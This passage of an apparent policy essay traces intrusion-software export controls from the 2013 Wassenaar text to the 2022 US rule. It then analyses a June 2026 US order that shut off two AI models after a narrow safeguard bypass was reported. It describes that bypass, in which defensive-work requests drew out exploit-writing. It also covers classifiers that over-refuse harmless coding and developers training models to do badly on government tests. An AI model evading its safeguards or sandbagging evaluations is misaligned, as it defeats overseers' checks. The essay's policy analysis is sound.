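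Bratus also listed defensive products that fit the wording of the control. Antivirus companies run captured malware in an isolated environment to learn what it does, and they design that environment to communicate with intrusion software. In 2015 Cisco released a tool that attacked a piece of ransomware to recover the victim's key, and Bratus thought it met every item in the definition. Some of his examples depend on reading the text as literally as possible. He argued that the definition captures every traditional proof of concept, but a demonstration on a test machine with its protections switched off defeats no countermeasure. A reasonable licensing officer would probably have allowed many of these cases, but companies have to plan for an unreasonable one because they face the penalties if they guess wrong.

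His example of tools that generate exploits automatically is the most relevant today. In 2015 these tools belonged to a small research field. Models such as Mythos Preview can now write exploits on request.

Human-rights groups, by contrast, wanted the control. Anderson joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and three other organisations in submitting *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015). Two weeks before the deadline, somebody leaked Hacking Team's internal documents, which named customers in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. The groups cited the leak as further proof that these sales needed supervision. But they objected that the US draft was stricter than the Wassenaar text, above all because it dropped the mass-market exemption. Since most of the companies the control targeted were not American,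 a stricter American rule would burden American researchers without protecting any more dissidents.

The groups proposed to restore that exemption, to give general permission for sales of testing tools to non-government users, and to limit the technology control to transfers to governments or for military and police purposes. The last change would have made the control depend on who would use the technology and for what, which the definition did not do. It would also have removed almost every conversation between researchers from the control, although a spyware company could presumably have tried to route its know-how through a private intermediary.

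### Back to Wassenaar

BIS received almost 300 comments. Human-rights groups had shown how it could soften its draft, but some of the faults were in the Wassenaar text, including the phrase about communicating with intrusion software, and an American exception would not have helped a researcher in Germany or Japan. The United States renegotiated the entries in 2016 and 2017. The members, who change the lists only by consensus, published the result in December 2017.

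There were three significant changes. First, "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with", which aimed the entries at systems that give orders to hidden software and made them a much poorer fit for environments that merely observe malware. Second, a note exempted products that only deliver ordinary updates with the permission of a system's owner or administrator, since an updater also sends code to a machine and changes its programs. Third, and most important for researchers, another note exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

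Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Boston can now send her notes to Norway, and copy in CERT/CC, without a licence. The exemption depends on who receives the notes and why she sends them, so sending them to a friend at a foreign university who simply wants to learn the technique isn't a disclosure under this definition and needs some other exemption.

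### The US rule of October 2021

BIS took almost four more years to put the revised entries into American law. It published an interim rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October 2021, to take effect on 19 January 2022, and later delayed the effective date to 7 March. The Commerce Department wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

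The list entries still apply to nearly every destination, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), permits most exports without an application. To use it, an exporter has to check the destination, the customer and the intended use.

Nobody may use ACE for Group E countries such as Iran and North Korea, which are under the strictest US restrictions. Group D is a much larger set of countries that raise concerns over national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. It includes China and Russia, but also Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. ACE doesn't cover sales to governments in Group D, though it allows some sharing with incident response teams and police in Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. Among private customers in the Group D countries of greatest concern, such as China, it covers banks, insurers, hospitals, American subsidiaries and anyone taking part in vulnerability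 disclosure or incident response.

Finally, an exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition had no such consent test. The test also catches spyware sales to friendly governments. A vendor that sells a phone-hacking system to a Swedish police force, for example, needs a licence because it knows that the phones' owners won't agree to the hacking. Some spyware also falls under an older US control on devices for secret listening, which requires a licence for every destination.

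The table follows the three exports through each version of the control.

| | Wassenaar text of 2013 | US proposal of 2015 | US rule since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher sends a foreign maintainer an exploit and unpublished notes on building it | No licence for the exploit, licence for the notes | Same, for every country except Canada | No licence if the purpose is to get the flaw fixed |
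| Company sells a penetration-testing tool to a foreign bank | Licence, unless the tool is on general sale | Licence, for every country except Canada | Usually no licence, even for a private bank in China |
| Vendor sells a spyware system to a foreign security service | Licence for everything except the spyware itself | Same, with refusal likely if the system uses zero-days | Licence |

The middle row is slightly simplified. Many testing tools contain enough encryption to remain subject to the separate encryption rules, which have their own exceptions. In 2022 BIS added the same consent test to those rules so that sellers couldn't avoid the test by building encryption into a hacking tool.

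ACE also mostly resolves Bratus's worry about his students. It covers deemed exports, so he could explain an unpublished attack to a Chinese student without a licence, as long as the student wasn't acting for the Chinese government. He would still need a licence for an Iranian student if the information wasn't otherwise exempt.

A difficulty remains for people who work with governments in Group D. The note on vulnerability disclosure exempts technology, whoever receives it, but not software. A researcher can therefore describe a flaw to a state-owned manufacturer in China, but she needs a licence to send it a controlled tool that generates and delivers the exploit, even if she is helping to repair a product. One company told BIS that it would have to check the government connections of foreign researchers, including freelancers who find bugs for rewards, before talking to them. BIS agreed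 that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May. It argued that people acting for those governments could otherwise collect the tools for them.

BIS estimated that the 2021 rule would lead to 170 new licence applications a year, whereas Google alone had expected thousands under the 2015 proposal. The BIS estimate is shaky. BIS took 120 of the 170 from records of earlier shipments and derived the other 50 by assuming, without explanation, that 0.03% of a much larger number of technology exports would need a licence. The resulting cost of $2,520 a year covers only the time spent filling in forms and leaves out the cost of lawyers who decide whether a form is necessary. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better figure. The number of comments is probably a better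 guide to the burden. The 2015 draft drew almost 300, while the 2021 rule drew 12, mostly about unclear terms.

### How far the first version failed

The 2015 proposal never took effect in the United States. But the European Union added the 2013 entries to its dual-use list at the end of 2014, and a company in Italy or Germany has needed a licence to export the controlled items ever since. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) still includes Wassenaar among its sources. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported that members had again updated the lists.

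European researchers therefore worked for several years under much the same wording that had caused the American outcry, and security research did not collapse as predicted. One likely reason is that Europe kept the exemption for software on general sale, which the American draft had removed. Europe's list also governs exports out of the Union and has no broad equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so it treats the movement of people differently. The control still did some harm. In September 2015 the organiser of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo announced that Hewlett-Packard had withdrawn as sponsor because of the legal difficulty of complying with Japan's version. The contest existed to get flaws to the phone makers, so defenders lost something. Nobody seems to have counted the reports that researchers decided not to send, so the total harm is unknown.

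Most of the failure came from how the United States proposed to apply the control, but the control's vague entry on technology would have needed revision anyway.

### Whether it restrained the spyware companies

Hacking Team is the clearest test of the control. Its leaked customer list is weak evidence of the control's effect, because many of the sales predated the European rules. Italy's licensing decisions are more informative. Italy first met the new requirement by giving Hacking Team a general licence, which let it sell to dozens of countries without applying for each sale. In spring 2016, about nine months after the leak, the economic development ministry revoked that licence, and Hacking Team had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU.

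So the control gave Italy a way to restrict Hacking Team, but Italy used it only after a thief had revealed the company's customers. It's also hard to separate the damage done by the revocation from that done by the leak, which exposed the company's source code and embarrassed its buyers. Hacking Team survived both for a while. New owners took it over in 2019, and its successor, Memento Labs, was still selling spyware in 2025.

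In 2020 German investigators searched FinFisher's offices over suspected unlicensed exports, and by 2022 its companies were insolvent. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence. These charges are the best evidence that the control had some force, but they came eight years after the alleged 2015 deal, too late to stop the buyers from using the software.

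The control can't stop sales that the exporter's own government is willing to license, and some governments see spyware sales as a useful favour to their allies. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, but its export law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so new entries apply there without further legislation. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO Group's exports, so the company could comply with the law even though several governments used its Pegasus system against journalists and opposition politicians.

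The EU tried to influence that decision by changing the criteria. The European Commission (2016) proposed wider controls on surveillance exports to prevent human-rights violations, and a weaker version became law in 2021. Exporters now also need a licence for unlisted surveillance tools if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use the tools for internal repression. But national officials still decide, and they seldom publish details of the sales they refuse. The deals that the control prevented are therefore mostly unknown to the public, which biases any assessment of its effects towards the cases where it failed.

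The United States has since relied more on measures against particular companies. On 3 November 2021, two weeks after publishing the ACE rule, the Commerce Department put NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default. In March 2024 the Treasury went further and sanctioned Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and its founder, Tal Dilian. Treasury sanctions freeze a target's assets in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with it.

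These measures don't need the cooperation of the company's own government, which is why they could reach NSO when Israeli licensing did not. They also avoid the problem of definition, because officials could name NSO Group instead of having to describe "intrusion software" in words that would fit FinFisher and not Metasploit. NSO soon had trouble with its lenders, and the rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts. Lawsuits and bad publicity arrived at the same time, so these troubles can't be attributed to the listing alone.

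Listings come after a company has done enough harm to attract attention, and its managers can set up a new firm under another name. They have little effect on a vendor that doesn't need American customers, suppliers or banks. A government can also remove a company as easily as it added it, for reasons that may have little to do with the company's conduct. A licensing requirement, by contrast, applies to every seller from the start, including the ones nobody has heard of. It would do more if governments refused more licences and told the public which ones they had granted.

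## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order restricted the two AI models by name, much as the department had restricted NSO Group, and the department withdrew it 18 days later.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, of whom there were about 200 by then, according to SC Media. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US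 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a way past a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks at once.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a narrower bypass. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that their warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Politico reported that the administration also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

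At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A company can block internet addresses by location, but an address in Chicago doesn't reveal whether the person using it is a Brazilian citizen. Checking nationality is harder still for business customers, since one account may serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never deals with directly. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, which might allow a narrower shutdown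 in future.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. Glasswing partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out with the government how to extend access to them.

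### How a letter can impose a licence

Exporters normally work out for themselves whether they need a licence, but BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that a particular item needs one. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments first. BIS had sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about sales of physical goods to China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering the use of a service by nearly everyone on Earth.

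The department relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets it put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or be used for their purposes.

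The military-intelligence rule covers the risk the government fears, but the letter is broader than the rule. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the letter also stopped a bank in London and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The government could reply that a control on a few countries could be evaded, because a Chinese officer can pose as a British customer. That is true, but the officer could as easily pose as an American, so a rule that let Americans in could be evaded too.

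The section on emerging technologies raises a different problem. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as the blueprint for a missile engine, but Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it.

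### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto uses Fable, a server in the United States computes the answer and sends it back. The weights never leave the country. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

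Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Critics argue that nobody would propose such a bill if BIS already had that power. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The three opinions are the stronger objection. An agency can change its mind, but BIS dropped a published position in a private letter, and other companies could not tell whether it still applied to them.

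The letter of 26 June did not withdraw the new reading. Reddie quotes Lutnick's wording, which lifts the requirement for listed users "including deemed exports and reexports". This exemption makes sense only if the department thinks that letting a foreigner use the model in the United States is a deemed export.

BIS could have made a narrower argument. Unpublished notes on how to make an exploit reliable can count as controlled technology under the intrusion-software entries now in force. If a model writes such notes for a customer abroad and no exemption applies, the company running it is arguably exporting them. That might justify requiring a licence for certain kinds of output, but it would not justify requiring one for other uses, such as helping a Canadian lawyer with a brief.

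Anthropic did not sue over the order. The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, which sells litigation software built on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted a judge to vacate the order and would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

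Legion dropped its case once foreign users had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No judge has ruled on that question, so BIS could send a similar letter at any time on the same two grounds.

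### What the government feared and what the report showed

The administration cited national security and said it feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards. Anthropic's own descriptions made that fear credible. The company says no other model finds and exploits vulnerabilities as well as Mythos 5, and Fable is the same model behind a filter. If the filter had really failed, anyone with an account could have used Fable for attacks. Officials could not have taken back exploits that attackers had already written, so an official who heard on a Friday that the filter had failed had good reason to act before Monday.

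Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, saying that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Whether the order was justified depends on how much the bypass would have helped an attacker. The bypass reportedly used requests for ordinary defensive work to draw out capabilities that the safeguards were meant to withhold. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

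Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, though anyone with the report could repeat the test. Because even a small model passed, the task was too easy to show how much further Fable might have gone on a harder one. The comparison is good evidence that the Amazon report did not show unusual danger, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would have held against a patient attacker.

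Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read the unpublished paper at Anthropic's request before the order, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She concludes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the paper shows defenders' daily work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. She doesn't consider this a bypass, and argues that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years renegotiating the intrusion-software control. Other experts can't check her reading or Anthropic's until someone publishes the paper.

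On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had 42 signatures when iTnews published *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order took tools away from defenders while attackers carried on. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all. AI Village, a group of AI security specialists that helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate their companies.

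Zack Korman, a security startup co-founder, thought the letter contradicted itself, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little when Fable and Mythos disappear. He has a point, but the loss was different for each model. To the extent that Anthropic is right about Mythos 5's abilities, Glasswing partners lost something scarce when it was shut off. Fable's users lost a strong programming assistant, but its best cybersecurity skills were already blocked, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For them, the harm came mostly from the sudden interruption.

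The reported bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to partners Anthropic had chosen. The government then released Mythos first, to American organisations, and kept Fable unavailable for another four days. This sequence suggests that officials cared about who had the underlying model as well as the safeguards on the public version.

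Some people saw a political motive in the order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described but faced no order, which supports the view that the order was aimed at Anthropic. But the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, so Anthropic was not its only concern.

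Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, under a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and stops those that look dangerous. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many probably harmless requests as a margin of safety, and the new one refuses more of them during routine coding and debugging.

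Anthropic hasn't published how often this happens, but even a low rate matters because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that stops nearly all harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones will block about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Many of those will come from people trying to fix software. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris calls this "friendly fire" and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. In August, Claude refused to examine Madhavapeddy's own library, which supports her argument, though the older classifier might have blocked his request too.

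The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order. CAISI could presumably have tested the Amazon findings in a few days, before Lutnick signed the letter.

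Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It agreed to set aside computing power for government research, join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find out about it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The scale needs outside review, because Anthropic drew it up during a dispute and its own case comes out well on it. But the criteria are sensible, and a regulator who had agreed to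 them in May could have checked the Amazon report against them.

### The 2015 proposal and the 2026 order compared

| | US proposal of 2015 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Draft regulation, published in full | Letter to one company |
| What needed a licence | Tools and technology around "intrusion software", whoever made them | Use of two named models |
| Who needed one | Exporters to every country except Canada | Anthropic, for any foreign user, including its own staff |
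| Time to object | Two months, before anything took effect | None |
| Effect on defenders | Feared, but never happened in the US | Immediate |
| Relief | New Wassenaar text in 2017, US rule in force from 2022 | Listed US organisations after 14 days, everyone else's licence requirement lifted after 18 |
| What remained | A narrower control with exemptions for disclosure and incident response | No rule, a stricter classifier and Anthropic's promises |

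Both measures also restricted defenders, but for different reasons. The 2015 draft described dangerous tools in general terms that also covered the tools researchers use. The 2026 order named specific models, and because the same model can both repair and attack software, the order restricted every use. In the running example, the 2017 exemption protects the notes that the researcher in Boston sends to Norway, but the June order would have prevented the maintainer there from using Fable to fix the flaw.

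One advantage of the order was its speed. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released its product, while the intrusion-software control took more than eight years to reach American law. If a company released a model that let anyone break into hospitals, a comment period would be too slow. But BIS learned from public comments in 2015 that its draft would hurt the people it was meant to protect. In 2026 it learned this from an open letter and two weeks of negotiations, after the models had been shut off.

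Speed also gave the government bargaining power it lacked in 2015, when hundreds of companies and researchers shared the burden and objected together. In 2026 one company faced the loss of its best products while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion. Its customers could complain, but only Anthropic could end the shutdown, which it did by negotiating. HSF Kramer advises other firms that cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit. That is probably good advice for each firm, but if they all follow it, no court will rule on the limits of BIS's authority.

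On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. Moussouris worries that every American developer now has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive to avoid being singled out next. Foreign developers don't face this pressure. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also did little to slow attackers, who could use Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5 throughout.

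Nobody seems to have measured how much the shutdown harmed defenders. Glasswing partners in the United States went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those elsewhere for longer, but there is no public estimate of how many flaws they would have found or fixed in that time. Customers outside the United States also learned that a letter could end their access to American models in an evening, which may lead some of them to choose other suppliers.

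### The voluntary review of new models

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created Gold Eagle and set up a voluntary review of new AI models. Under the text on the White House website, several agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Tom's Hardware reported that a May draft had allowed 90 days of access.

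The executive order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. Lutnick's letter didn't strictly contradict that, since it relied on export law. But a developer can hardly treat the review as optional when the same administration can stop its product in 90 minutes. Taking part in the review doesn't guarantee protection from such an order either, since Anthropic had shown Fable to the government before its release.

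Some testing had started earlier. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By 24 June, officials were pressing Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

The White House finished the framework for the review by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies that weren't invited to the briefings didn't know the rules. Allied governments also didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans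 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The known details of the framework come from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly final.

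The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it released. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves classified, since a list of the skills the government fears most would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. These reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, the length of the review or the choice of partners.

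In October there was still no public definition of a covered model and no published standard for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These centres would be a better check on developers than on the NSA, because they don't depend on AI companies for money but do depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

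The framework excludes open models and reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. The days before release matter most for these models. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable because it runs on servers that Anthropic controls, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even if the framework had included open models, it would not have affected Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer had no reason to give it to the NSA.

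## What a control on AI could cover and how compliance could be checked

Lutnick's letter named two products, so there was no question whether it covered Fable 5. But a rule that names products goes out of date with the next release, so a lasting control needs a general description of what it covers. Governments could base that description on what a developer designed the AI for, how much computing went into training it, what it can do, who uses it, or what they use it for.

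| Rule defined by | Defensive work it would catch by mistake | What it would miss | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Testing tools, and models tuned for defenders | General models that are good at attacks anyway | Training records, contracts, marketing |
| Training compute | Work that needs a private copy of a large model | Small specialised models, and later ones that need less computing | Chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use |
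| Measured capability | Repair work, which needs the same skills as attacks | Models that do badly on the chosen test | Test results, if the inspector can rerun the test |
| User | Work by volunteers and foreigners without approval | Approved people who misuse their access, and stolen accounts | Customer lists, identity records, logs |
| End use | Little, if the wording is careful | Anyone who lies about the purpose | Contracts, and written permission from system owners |

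The volunteer who maintains the invented compression library lives in Norway and asks an American model to find and repair the flaws in her own code. Any sensible rule should allow this, which makes her case a good test.

### Design purpose

The 2013 control on intrusion software depended partly on what a product was designed to do, since it covered products "specially designed" to work with such software. A similar rule for AI might require a licence to export any model that its developer built or modified to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

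Such a rule would cover the wrong models. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing OpenAI model that the company offered to vetted experts. The rule would cover it because OpenAI adapted it for security work. It would probably miss Mythos 5, a general model that Anthropic says is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the Norwegian maintainer could use Mythos 5 freely but would need a licence for GPT-5.4-Cyber, the model adapted to her task.

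Inspectors would also have little evidence of a model's purpose. They could read the developer's training records and advertising, but a company can remove the word "cyber" from both without changing the model much. Spyware was easier to define by purpose, because a program that hides on a phone and records through its microphone has few other uses.

A control based on design purpose works better for the software people build around a model than for the model itself. An attacker's system might choose targets across the internet, disguise its traffic, and keep its access after the owner restarts the machine. A maintainer needs none of these functions to repair her library. A rule limited to them would not affect most scanners, though companies that imitate attackers to test a client's defences would still need an exemption.

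### Training compute

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to control AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that fewer than five models in the world exceeded this threshold. BIS would have denied licences by default for destinations outside a group of allied countries.

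The rule never had any effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission also removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A compute threshold is attractive because crossing it is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. Reaching 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 20,000 chips running for about 145 days. Buying and running that many chips creates purchase records and a large electricity bill, which an inspector can compare with the developer's own logs.

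A fixed threshold on training operations becomes less useful as training improves. If new chips are four times as fast, 5,000 of them can do the work of 20,000 older ones in the same time, so many more companies can cross the threshold. Developers also learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the number needed falls to a third each year, a model with worrying cyber skills that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. By then, a model below the threshold could do what the rule was meant to control, while the threshold would still cover large, unremarkable models. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models.

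Developers can also make a small model much better by training it on a large model's answers. The threshold doesn't count computing used later to run the model, and an attacker can give a weaker model more time and more attempts.

The rule would not have affected the Norwegian maintainer unless she wanted her own copy of the model, because 4E091 covered weights and she only needs answers from a model on the developer's servers. A control on giving away or selling the model is worth having, but it would not have stopped an attacker with an account from misusing the hosted service.

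### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports, along with 17 from biomedicine and solar power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the first part of the catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances, and the second lists those whose export is restricted.

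The announcement from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), is a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries gave no date for adopting the final list. A registration requirement took effect at once and applies until the revised catalogue is in force. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. This applies to selling or licensing the technology abroad, and also when its owner comes under foreign control.

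The draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Inspectors can check this easily by counting the parameters in a file. But size is an even rougher guide to cyber skill than training compute. DeepSeek V4-Pro is under the limit, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it about as good on short cyber tasks as a leading closed model released five months earlier. It also uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, so two models of the same total size can differ greatly in how much computing they do.

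Two other entries describe cyber capability directly. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI (mutating malware means altering it, usually so that security software no longer recognises it). It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry explains the ban in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), saying that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

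Separating vulnerability discovery from malware is sensible for specialised tools but hard to apply to a general model, since a model that can find a flaw and prove it can often write the attack too. In the answers reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson didn't explain whether the ban would cover such a model.

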